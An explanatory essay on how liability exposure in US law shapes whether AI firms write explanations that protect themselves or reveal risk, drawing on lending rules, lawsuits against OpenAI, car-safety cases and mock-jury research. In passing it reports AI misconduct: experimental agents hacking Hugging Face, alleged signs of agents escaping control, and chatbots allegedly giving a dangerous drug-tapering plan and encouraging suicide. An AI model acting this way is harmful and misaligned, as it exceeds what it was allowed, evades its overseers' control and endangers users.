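# How liability exposure shapes which AI explanations firms choose to produce

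## What counts as an AI explanation, and how a lawsuit can reach it

An AI explanation is any account that a firm gives of why an AI system acted as it did or what risks the system carries. It may be two lines in a letter to a bank customer or a long report on a whole model. Liability exposure is the expected cost to a firm of lawsuits and penalties, including damages, defence costs and settlements. The people who write explanations know that an injured person's lawyer may read them to a jury. Does that knowledge lead firms to write explanations that protect the firm or ones that reveal risk? The question is most pressing in the United States, where the parties to a lawsuit must hand over internal documents, so most of the cases come from American law.

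A bank that denies a loan because a scoring model rated the applicant too low must tell her why. Under Regulation B, the federal rule on credit notices, the bank can't just say that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the rule, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored (*Comment for 1002.9*). In 2023 the CFPB applied this to AI, saying that a lender using a complex model could not pick reasons from a sample checklist if they were not the real ones. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) pointed out that the withdrawal changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation, so the duty to give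 true reasons stands.

The second person is a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, and in effect practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a letter of reasons, so if the parents want to learn why ChatGPT gave that advice, and what OpenAI knew about such advice, they will have to find out largely through the court. Many others are in the same position. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints against the company from two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy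 group behind it.

### Four kinds of explanation

The bank's letter gives reasons for a single decision. Software often computes such reasons, and the firm that uses the model sends them to the person affected. Legal scholars studied this kind of explanation early. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, examined what American law already demands of human decision-makers in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They argued that explanations take time and effort, so society asks for one only when a decision affects someone else, finding an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. People then want to know how much a particular input influenced the outcome. A useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision,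 and why two similar cases came out differently.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also proposed a way to check an explanation. For an input *x*, such as a loan application, the model gives an output *ŷ*, such as "deny". A separate explanation system supplies a simple rule that makes its own prediction *ỹ* from the same input. If *ŷ* and *ỹ* agree for *x*, and still agree when someone changes *x* slightly by raising the income, the explanation is faithful for that case and ones close to it. The test doesn't require opening up the model, which eases worries about trade secrets. They recommended that, for now, the law hold AI systems to roughly the standard of explanation it sets for people. Their definition of an explanation suits the loan applicant well but covers much less of what the parents in the epilepsy case would want to know.

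Some explanations describe an AI system as a whole and not its dealings with any particular user. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, and some developers publish separate risk reports as well. Customers, regulators, journalists and rival developers read these documents. A developer can also be sued over its published statements about safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge of the eight attorneys general is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe.

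One kind of AI explanation is a firm's account of an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in August the company published a 37-page technical report on the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI reported in it that it had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis, which ran to 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own report covered the full period, from before the attack to the days after it.

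The last category is internal research and logs. Engineers write memos, test results and chat messages for their colleagues, and outsiders rarely see them unless a court or regulator insists. An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced, which the firm keeps for later checking. Records matter more for machines than for people, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues noticed early. A doctor who never wrote down the reasons for a diagnosis can still give them when a patient sues, but if an AI system deletes its working data as it goes, no one can reconstruct the decision. The firm therefore decides whether an explanation will be possible when it designs the system, before anyone has been harmed.

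Firms do not serve all these readers equally. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) distinguish three groups: decision makers who work with a system, such as doctors; decision subjects affected by its decisions, such as patients; and the lawyers who represent them. They argue that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to decision makers but no incentive to make them useful to decision subjects, who might use them to contest the result. A decision subject's lawyer often starts without access to the system and may struggle to interpret the raw data after getting it.

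### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most injury claims in the United States rest on tort law, which is largely made by judges and differs from state to state. Its general standard is negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts judge care partly by whether a firm obeyed safety statutes and followed industry standards. Careful testing and effective safeguards therefore give a developer a defence even when its system hurts someone.

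Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add others. Product liability, the law on defective goods, mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that where liability is strict, the defendant's explanation of why it acted is irrelevant to whether it is liable. But the plaintiff still has to show that the system caused the injury, and a log of the conversation may be the best evidence.

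A failure-to-warn claim is narrower. The plaintiff argues that the firm knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately warn the people at risk. Courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish reckless or malicious conduct. In California, a plaintiff can obtain them by proving, among other things, that the defendant consciously disregarded the safety of others. Against a corporation, that state of mind must belong to an officer, director or managing agent, so it can matter a good deal who sent or received an email.

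Under these rules, much depends on whether a harm was "foreseeable" and what the maker "knew". If a third party misuses a product in a way the maker could not foresee, modern courts tend to treat the misuse as an intervening cause and not hold the maker liable. van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies' own acknowledgements of possible misuse tend to support a finding that the misuse was foreseeable. If a system card says that a model might help an attacker write a computer worm, that informs the public, but it can also be used as evidence by someone whose computer such a worm later destroys.

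Two recent lawsuits against OpenAI concern what the company knew or could have foreseen. OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no means of knowing the shooter's plans and did not owe anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, and no injured individual is seeking damages, but the claim still centres on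 what the company knew beforehand. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents, which is close to what OpenAI reported in its own account of the incident in August.

The loan applicant may also have to argue about what the lender intended. Some discrimination law has let plaintiffs rely on statistics. If a lender's criteria disproportionately excluded one group, the lender had to justify them, whatever it had intended. In April 2026 the CFPB removed this "effects test" from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the law. Where they do, an applicant who suspects discrimination will need evidence of intent, most of which will be in the lender's files.

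### One memo in a lawsuit

Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company writes to her manager: "In 4 of 200 test conversations the model gave a user with epilepsy a plan for coming off medication. I would hold the launch until we fix this." The company launches on schedule. A year later a user with epilepsy follows such a plan and dies, and the family sues.

A lawsuit can reach the memo only if it still exists. Companies may generally delete old documents under a retention policy unless a rule requires them to keep the material. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve whatever is relevant, but a firm that never ran the 200 conversations has no record of them to preserve. For lost records, Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite precedents that range from drawing an inference against the party that should have had the information to imposing liability for unreasonable record-keeping.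 Federal courts are more restrained with electronic files. A judge may tell jurors to presume that a lost file was unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. The family's lawyers do not need to know that the memo exists, because they can ask for all documents about medical advice. The company must then search for them, within limits that keep the cost in proportion to the case. Public authorities can demand documents before they sue, as California did with OpenAI. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than material already public, blog posts that the state calls self-serving, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. This is only the state's account, but it shows that a firm may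 be able to provide much less explanation than an authority demands, at least for a time.

The company's lawyers then look for grounds to withhold the memo. Privilege keeps certain communications, such as legal advice, out of discovery. A message from an engineer to her manager about a launch date is an ordinary business document, and copying in a lawyer does not change that. The claim to privilege would be much stronger if the company's lawyer had asked for the test results in order to advise on legal risk. A related protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation, but a court can order disclosure of some of it if the other side shows a substantial need. The company normally has to list what it withholds, and the family can ask the judge to rule on the claim. Privilege does not apply if the client used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. It never covers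 the underlying facts, so the family's lawyers can still ask the engineer, under oath, what happened in the 200 conversations.

Even if the company produces the memo, a jury may never hear it. van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, so the memo is more likely to raise the price of a settlement. If a case goes to trial, the two sides argue beforehand about what jurors may hear. In California in September 2026, social media companies and teenage plaintiffs were arguing over, among other things, evidence of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. The judge would probably admit the engineer's memo, because a company cannot usually object to its own employees' statements about their work as hearsay. The family's lawyer would argue that the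 memo proves the company knew of the danger. The defence could use it to show that the company tested for the danger, but would then have to explain why the company launched anyway.

### Protective and risk-revealing explanations

A protective explanation is one that a firm chooses because it lowers the firm's expected legal cost, whether or not it is true. A risk-revealing explanation is one that tells outsiders about a danger they could not otherwise see. An explanation can be both, since the first definition concerns the firm's motive and the second concerns what outsiders learn. For example, a warning that a chatbot may give dangerous advice about medication could fit both, because it tells users something they might not know and gives the company an answer to a failure-to-warn claim. The engineer's memo identifies a danger, but it reveals nothing to outsiders while it stays inside the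 company. A lawsuit could make it risk-revealing by forcing the company to disclose it.

A protective explanation can be true. If OpenAI could not have known what the Florida State shooter planned, its account is both true and protective. The credit rules also give lenders some choice in how they explain a decision. A lender must include every principal reason, but under the CFPB's commentary it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It may also choose how to select the reasons. For example, it can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants.

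The choice can matter, as in this invented example. Suppose she scores 10 points for length of residence, where borderline applicants average 18 and all applicants average 20. She scores 20 for existing debt, where borderline applicants average 25 and all applicants average 34. Residence is her worst factor under the first method, because she falls 8 points short on it and only 5 on debt. Under the second method she falls 10 points short on residence and 14 on debt, so debt is her worst factor. Both answers are accurate. With a dozen factors and room for about four reasons, the method could decide which ones she sees. A lender that preferred one list for legal reasons would be giving her a protective explanation without telling her anything untrue.

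It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a firm wrote an explanation to protect itself from liability. An incident report may be vague because a lawyer advised it, because the firm wrote it in haste, or because nobody yet understood the incident. To show that liability shaped the text, a researcher would need to know what the firm would have written if it had faced less legal risk.

### Three views, and why medicine is the usual comparison

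One view is that liability leads firms to protect themselves by investigating less, writing less down and choosing words that a plaintiff cannot use against them. A second is that liability brings risks into the open, because firms benefit from warning people and from being able to show they took care, and because discovery exposes what they would have kept to themselves. A third is that competition, reputation, regulation and trade secrecy shape what firms explain more than the threat of lawsuits does. Some people hold the first two views together. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect liability to encourage precautions, but also warn that it could discourage companies from documenting risks for fear of helping plaintiffs. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA reasoned that disclosures and audits help injured people trace the cause of a harm and decide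 whether to sue, while firms can benefit from better information about which processes are defensible.

There appear to be no direct measurements of how AI firms change their explanations in response to liability, so people who argue about the question usually turn to medicine. Doctors have faced malpractice suits for generations. They make consequential decisions about people who cannot easily check them, and they write notes for the next doctor that a plaintiff's lawyer may later use. Researchers have also spent decades studying defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests, treatments or refusals to treat in order to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Mansi and colleagues report from that literature that doctors worried about malpractice order more tests and narrow the range of patients or procedures they take on, but also spend more time explaining risks.

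## The view that liability leads firms to protect themselves

When a company tests for a danger and records what it finds, it creates evidence that a plaintiff's lawyer can use to show that the company knew about the problem, and when it found out. If the company had never run the tests, the lawyer could argue only that it should have known, which is harder to prove and much less likely to bring punitive damages. People who expect liability to make firms defensive think that firms will anticipate this, investigate less, and word whatever they do record with a lawsuit in mind.

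VandeHei and Allen (2026) applied this view to AI companies in *Behind the Curtain*, an October column on the news site Axios. They argued that no industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly as AI. They imagined a plaintiff's lawyer reading jurors the public warnings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, then pointing out that both companies sold the product anyway. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they concluded. They expected the companies' chief lawyers to push hard to tone down such warnings.

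This is a forecast by two journalists, who named no company whose lawyers have already done it. They also said that defence lawyers will reply that the labs spoke about dangers often and took pains to protect users. The public warnings they describe count slightly against the forecast, because Altman and Amodei gave them when people could already sue their companies. But a general warning does a firm less damage in court than a test result does. A lawyer would struggle to connect a speech about the dangers of advanced AI with one woman's schedule for coming off epilepsy medication, but could easily connect the memo with it. General counsels might therefore allow the speeches and worry about the tests.

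### What it costs a firm to look

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI company.

Suppose that a product could cause a harm of $100 million. If the firm does not investigate, there is a 2% chance that the harm happens. If it does happen, there is a 30% chance that the firm has to pay for it. The firm's expected cost is

0.02 × 0.30 × $100 million = $0.6 million.

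Now suppose that the firm investigates, records the risk and spends $0.1 million on a partial fix. The chance of harm falls to 1.5%. But the plaintiffs can now prove what the firm knew, so the chance of liability rises to 60%, and punitive damages bring the award to $150 million. The firm's expected cost is

0.015 × 0.60 × $150 million + $0.1 million = $1.45 million.

The firm is $0.85 million better off if it does not look, but the public is worse off. Looking would cost $0.1 million and reduce expected harm by $0.5 million, from $2 million to $1.5 million.

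It helps to separate the two things that the record does in court.

| What the firm does | Chance of harm | Chance of liability | Award | Firm's expected cost, with any fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | 2% | 30% | $100m | $0.6m |
| Looks, and the record has no effect in court | 1.5% | 30% | $100m | $0.55m |
| Looks, and the record raises only the award | 1.5% | 30% | $150m | $0.775m |
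| Looks, and the record raises only the chance of liability | 1.5% | 60% | $100m | $1.0m |
| Looks, and the record raises both | 1.5% | 60% | $150m | $1.45m |

If records had no effect in court, the firm would investigate, but it would gain only $50,000. The gain is small because the firm expects to pay for less than a third of the harm it causes, so it gets less than a third of the benefit of preventing harm. A small legal penalty for what it learns is therefore enough to stop it from investigating. If the award stays at $100 million, the firm stops investigating once the record raises the chance of liability above one in three. If the chance of liability stays at 30%, it stops once the award exceeds about $111 million. Under the original assumptions, the fix would have to cut the chance of harm from 2% to about 0.55% before the firm would investigate.

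The example favours the pessimists because it assumes that the investigation finds a danger. A firm deciding whether to run a test does not yet know the result, and a clean result would help its defence. The incentive to avoid testing should therefore be strongest where the firm already suspects a danger, which is also where the public would gain most from a test. The example also leaves out customers, regulators and the firm's own wish for a product that works.

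### Ignorance as a legal strategy

A firm can avoid knowledge without anyone ordering it to. A manager may decline to fund a test, or define it so narrowly that it can't find much. Staff may report a result by phone rather than in writing. Lawyers may ask researchers to soften or drop a finding, as plaintiffs accuse Meta's lawyers of doing with research on young users. Each of these methods leaves the firm with a convenient AI explanation. For example, a company that never tested for bad medical advice can protect itself by truthfully writing in its system card that it has no evidence of the model giving any.

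The law puts some limits on this strategy. A developer that skipped a test its competitors routinely run will look careless. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case, that a company counts as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The rule would apply to an executive who suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about epilepsy drugs and cancels the test for that reason, but not to one who never thought about epilepsy. The plaintiff must also prove the suspicion, usually from documents, and a firm that follows the strategy carefully will have few of them.

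*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes at length the best-documented example of defensive wording, which comes from General Motors (GM). The ignition switch in some GM cars could slip from "run" to "off", which cut the engine's power and could stop the airbags from inflating. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It did not tell the federal safety regulator about the defect until February 2014. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

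The regulator attached to its settlement with GM a confidential company memo that told staff to avoid "judgment words" in reports and presentations. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Titanic" and "powder keg". Others were "defect", "dangerous", "serious", "problem" and "safety". Another memo, for employees who drove company cars, listed "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" as an example of a comment that did not help to solve problems. GM officials classed the ignition switch as a customer convenience issue.

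Viscusi, an economist who has studied product risk for decades, thinks GM's habits were probably a response to how juries had treated carmakers' earlier safety studies. He concedes that nobody knows whether fear of litigation caused them. Some of the memo's advice has an innocent explanation, since engineers do write better reports when they stick to facts and avoid words like "Titanic". An engineering reason for banning the word "safety" is harder to find. The wording did not protect GM for long, and its engineers knew about the switch regardless of the words they used. The regulator fined the company $35 million, the most it could, and GM's recalls in 2014 cost it $4.1 billion.

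### Whether records really raise awards

The whole worked example depends on the assumption that a record hurts a firm in court. Carmakers have some reason to believe this. In the 1970s Ford calculated that a design change to reduce fires in its cars would cost $137.5 million, or $11 a car, and bring benefits of $49.6 million, counting each death by burning as a loss of $200,000. Ford had studied fires in cars that rolled over, but plaintiffs presented the analysis as proof of Ford's callousness in a case about a Ford Pinto that another car had hit from behind. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court later cut to $3.5 million.

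GM had a similar document. In 1973 an engineer named Edward Ivey calculated that preventing all fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. He added that a human life was "really beyond value, subjectively". The memo was central to a 1999 Los Angeles trial over a Chevrolet Malibu that caught fire after a drunk driver struck it, burning six people. The plaintiffs said GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per vehicle. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Jurors in an earlier Georgia trial had heard GM's analysis of fuel fires, and those who spoke to a reporter afterwards kept saying of GM that "they knew".

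No one can tell from such cases how much a document affected the outcome, because the trial can't be rerun without it. Without the Ivey memo, the Los Angeles jurors would still have heard about the burned children. The cases are also famous because the awards were enormous, so a company whose safety study persuaded a jury, or persuaded the plaintiff to drop the case, would not appear among them.

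Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tried to isolate the effect with an experiment in which separate groups of jury-eligible people, 489 in all, read different versions of one story. In the main versions, a carmaker chose not to redesign an electrical system, though the change would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. After reading standard instructions on punitive damages, participants said whether they would award any, and how much.

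In one version, the company had done no analysis and thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one. In another, it had compared costs and benefits, counting each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award. In a third, it used $3 million, the figure the federal car-safety regulator then used for its own rules. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life and estimate it from what people accept for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept $910 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death. At $3 million each, the ten lives in the story came to $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the redesign, so the company had reached the answer that the regulator's own method would give.

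Viscusi reported a follow-up study of 206 people in *Punitive Damages* (2002). In one version, a staff engineer had done an analysis that did not affect the design. In the other, the company explained that similar studies had led it to add reinforced doors and stability controls, and that it had spent the money on changes that might save more lives at less cost.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
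|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1m |
| Analysis with a life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5m |
| Analysis with a life at $3m | no lower | $10m |
| Analysis that the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3m |
| Analysis, with its purpose explained (sequel) | 76% | $1m |

The company that put the highest value on life, $3 million, received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suggests that this figure acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Jurors who wanted the company to care more about safety may have felt they had to go well above it. Viscusi had argued in the original article that liability should depend on the choice a firm makes about risk and cost, not on whether it did an analysis first.

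The experiment supports the higher award in the worked example, but not the higher chance of liability, because the courts in the scenario had already decided liability. With the $800,000 in compensation added to the median punitive award, the company pays $1.8 million with no analysis, $4.3 million with an analysis using the lower value of life and $10.8 million with one using the higher value. The worked example needed a rise of only 11% to deter the firm. The share of people favouring punitive damages did not rise much, but with 85% already in favour, there was little room for an increase. The abstract of an early version stated that risk analyses "boost the frequency" of punitive awards, while Viscusi's published abstract claims only that sound analyses did not reduce it.

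A more serious difficulty is that the experiment varied whether the company had put a price on lives and decided that the redesign cost too much, not whether it knew of a danger. Even the company with no analysis already suspected some risk. The engineer's memo about epilepsy reports a test result and recommends a delay, without weighing lives against costs. The carmaker in the experiment also left the old design in place until after the deaths, whereas the firm in the worked example pays for a partial fix. Jurors may well be gentler with a firm that found a problem and did something about it, but no experiment appears to have tested this.

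### MacCoun's reply and the limits of mock jurors

The psychologist Robert MacCoun replied to Viscusi in the same law journal with *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. He accepted the results and thought that nobody should find them surprising after the Pinto, but he disputed Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi had attributed the results to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Researchers demonstrate this bias by comparing the estimates of people who know the outcome with those of people who do not, but all of Viscusi's participants knew that people had died. The versions they read differed in the company's reason for not spending the money. MacCoun pointed out that Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely.

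MacCoun thought that the results might instead reflect a clash of values between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame. On that reading, jurors think it is worse to weigh a life against $400 per car and choose the money than to give the matter little thought. If hindsight bias explains the results, it would hurt a firm after any accident, whatever was in its files. But if jurors are punishing a trade-off they find offensive, the firm can protect itself either by making a safer choice or, often at lower cost, by making sure that no document shows the trade-off.

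The experiment also cannot show how much a real firm should fear its own records. MacCoun cautioned that simulations are good for showing that a bias exists but not for estimating its size in actual trials. Viscusi's participants answered alone, and groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. But in another experiment, with more than 3,000 participants, mock juries tended to award more than their members had favoured before discussing the case. Vidmar argued in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) that this could be because the jurors had heard a case that overwhelmingly favoured the plaintiff.

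Vidmar, a law professor at Duke University, reviewed a book of jury experiments by Viscusi and four co-authors. He reported that Exxon had largely funded the research and had cited it in its own litigation. He mainly objected that the mock trials were short and often left out most of the defence. In studies by other researchers, awards tended to fall when the defence proposed its own figure. Similarly, in Viscusi's sequel, a few sentences on the company's behalf were enough to bring the median award back to $1 million, and a real defence lawyer would have days to make the company's case.

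Punitive damages are also uncommon. Vidmar and a colleague counted about 23 awards a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998. Only slightly more than 7% of them were in product cases, or fewer than two a year in a large state. A company's lawyer may still worry about a rare award of $100 million, and the threat of one can raise the price of a settlement. But the low numbers make it doubtful that an ordinary test report does a firm as much damage as the worked example assumes.

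No independent team appears to have repeated Viscusi's experiment. The nearest thing to a replication is his own sequel, which is more than twenty years old. Both studies concerned cars. They make it plausible that jurors punish a company for a written decision to save money by accepting a known risk, but they do not show that jurors punish a company simply for investigating risks.

### Why stricter liability can discourage a firm from policing itself

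Making a firm pay for more of the harm can fail to solve the problem when the firm avoids looking because it expects to pay for only part of it, as Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explained in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. They analysed crimes and other deliberate wrongs by a company's employees, for which American law traditionally makes the company strictly liable. Strict liability works well to encourage what they call preventive measures, which make wrongs harder to commit or less rewarding, such as tighter security at a warehouse for prescription drugs. Monitoring, investigating and reporting, which they call policing measures, are different because they also make the authorities more likely to find out about the wrongs.

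A securities firm might record its brokers' telephone calls to catch fraud. Some brokers will behave better because they know about the recordings, which lowers the firm's expected penalties. Arlen and Kraakman call this the deterrent effect. Others will commit fraud anyway, and prosecutors can obtain the recordings and use them against the firm. This is the liability enhancement effect. A firm under strict liability will record the calls only if the deterrent effect is larger.

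In their numerical example, five employees commit a wrong if the firm does not monitor, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of 1/5. If the fine for each detected wrong is *F*, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*. With monitoring, only three employees commit a wrong, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring. It will therefore not monitor, even though monitoring would prevent two wrongs. Raising the fine does not change this, because both expected fines rise in proportion to *F*, which increases the amount the firm saves by not monitoring.

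The firm may monitor too little even when monitoring lowers its expected fines. In a variation on the example, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the probability of detection from 1/5 to 1/3. The firm's expected fines fall by a third of the fine, *F*. Suppose each wrong does harm *h*. The usual rule in economics is to set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, which here is 3*h*. The firm then saves *h*, while society avoids three wrongs and saves 3*h*. If the monitoring costs 2*h*, it is worth doing for society but not for the firm. A larger fine could close this gap, but it would also lead the firm to overspend on preventive measures and produce less than it should.

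The worked example about the $100 million harm has the same structure. If the chance of liability and the award stay the same, the partial fix cuts the firm's expected legal cost from $0.6 million to $0.45 million, which is the deterrent effect. The record then raises that cost to $1.35 million, which is the liability enhancement effect.

Arlen and Kraakman show that a rule based on duties, under which a firm pays only if it failed to monitor properly, avoids the problem. If proper monitoring costs *M* and the fine is 2*M*, the firm in their first example expects to pay 2*M* if it does not monitor and only *M* if it does, so it monitors, and the recordings no longer hurt it. But a court has to know what proper monitoring is. If it sets the standard too low, firms monitor too little, and uncertainty about the standard can also distort their choices. A firm that escapes all liability also has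 less reason to cut back on a risky activity. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a combination in which every firm pays something, but a firm that polices itself and reports what it finds pays much less. Legislators have tried related remedies, including privileges for companies' environmental audits.

This argument is theoretical, and a chatbot differs from a dishonest broker. But Arlen and Kraakman expected their analysis to apply, with some changes, to accidental harms where strict liability governs the activity. It seems to fit an AI developer that searches old conversations for dangerous medical advice. The search may find errors that the developer can fix, but it may also reveal injuries that no one would otherwise have traced to the chatbot. As a form of prevention, a filter that blocks advice on stopping epilepsy drugs reduces harm and creates little evidence, while policing the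 filter by studying how often it fails creates much more. Heavier liability could therefore lead a developer to install the filter but skip the study, making its product safer and its explanations less informative.

Most injury claims against AI developers do not rest on strict liability alone. Negligence resembles a duty-based rule, since careful testing is a defence to it. A developer that finds a danger through testing and removes it has a good defence, but it may not have one if it launches with only a partial fix, and the test will then be the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

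## The view that liability brings risks into the open

A developer that never runs the 200 conversations about epilepsy drugs also takes a legal risk. If a user dies, the family can argue that a careful company would have run the tests and warned people. Those who expect liability to bring risks into the open think this risk usually outweighs the risk of having a damaging memo on file. They argue that a firm that stays silent can lose a failure-to-warn case, that discovery exposes what a firm hides, that good records help prove reasonable care, and that a false assurance of safety is itself grounds for a suit. Each argument depends on courts behaving in a particular way.

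### What silence costs

A chatbot can warn people with epilepsy not to change their medication without consulting a doctor. Adding this warning costs the company almost nothing and gives it a reply to a failure-to-warn claim. A company that skips testing for dangers still has a duty to warn, because the duty also covers dangers it should have known about.

American courts have made it riskier for firms to stay silent about a danger by helping plaintiffs with a point that is hard to prove. A plaintiff normally has to show that the missing warning caused her injury, which means showing that she would have followed it. If she has died, she cannot testify to that. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains that judges have developed a "heeding presumption" for this problem, which lets such a case reach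 a jury on fairly weak evidence. However, a warning does not always satisfy the duty. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 drug case that Ramakrishnan quotes, Pennsylvania's highest court described duties ranging from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market.

How much a warning reveals depends on what courts accept as adequate. Users learn nothing new from "This chatbot can make mistakes." They would learn much more from "In our tests the model gave a dangerous plan for stopping epilepsy drugs in 4 of 200 conversations," but a plaintiff could use that warning to prove what the company knew. If judges accept the general warning, a firm has every reason to choose it, and the duty to warn will produce explanations that protect the firm but reveal very little.

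Courts must also decide whether a chatbot company owes the duty, and to whom. OpenAI denies that it had a relevant duty in the Florida State shooting case. The people in danger there were not using the chatbot, so an on-screen warning would not have reached them.

### Lawsuits as a source of information

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show what the firm did wrong, so her lawyers have a reason to investigate its testing, its safety technology, its internal arguments and the trade-offs it made. Under strict liability she could win without proving fault, and they would have less reason to look. Some legal scholars prefer negligence for this reason. Ramakrishnan thinks the argument has merit, and cites research on car recalls that private lawyers' investigations helped to start. What the lawyers find can also damage a firm's reputation, and several studies suggest that this deters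 firms more than the money they lose in court.

The GM ignition switch is a good example of liability exposing a risk. After a Georgia family's daughter died in a crash, an engineer working for their lawyer took the switch apart and discovered that GM had changed it without changing its part number. GM's memo about "judgment words" had not prevented the discovery.

The early suits against OpenAI have so far publicised and organised information more than they have uncovered it. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day. According to the complaint, this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Many other families have made similar allegations. The families' lawyers wrote these complaints before discovery began, so the details must have come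 from outside the court process.

Ramakrishnan uses the same complaints to support a change in the law. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the family reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Plaintiffs would then have less reason to investigate the developer, though perhaps not much less, because evidence of outrageous conduct would still raise the damages. Ramakrishnan also finds it arguably wrong to make an injured person with a strong case pay for an investigation so that everyone else can learn from it. The prospect of punitive damages gives plaintiffs a reason to search a company's files, but it also gives the company a reason to keep less in them.

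Discovery informs the public only if a case lasts long enough and the judge lets the material out. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed to settle five suits over harm to young users, and a settlement normally ends discovery. Judges also often let the parties keep what they exchange confidential, and then the public sees only what the lawyers file openly or read out at trial. Plaintiffs may also have trouble understanding what they obtain. Ramakrishnan points out that many outside experts used to work for the AI companies or rely on them for access to models, so a family may struggle to find a competent expert who is willing to testify.

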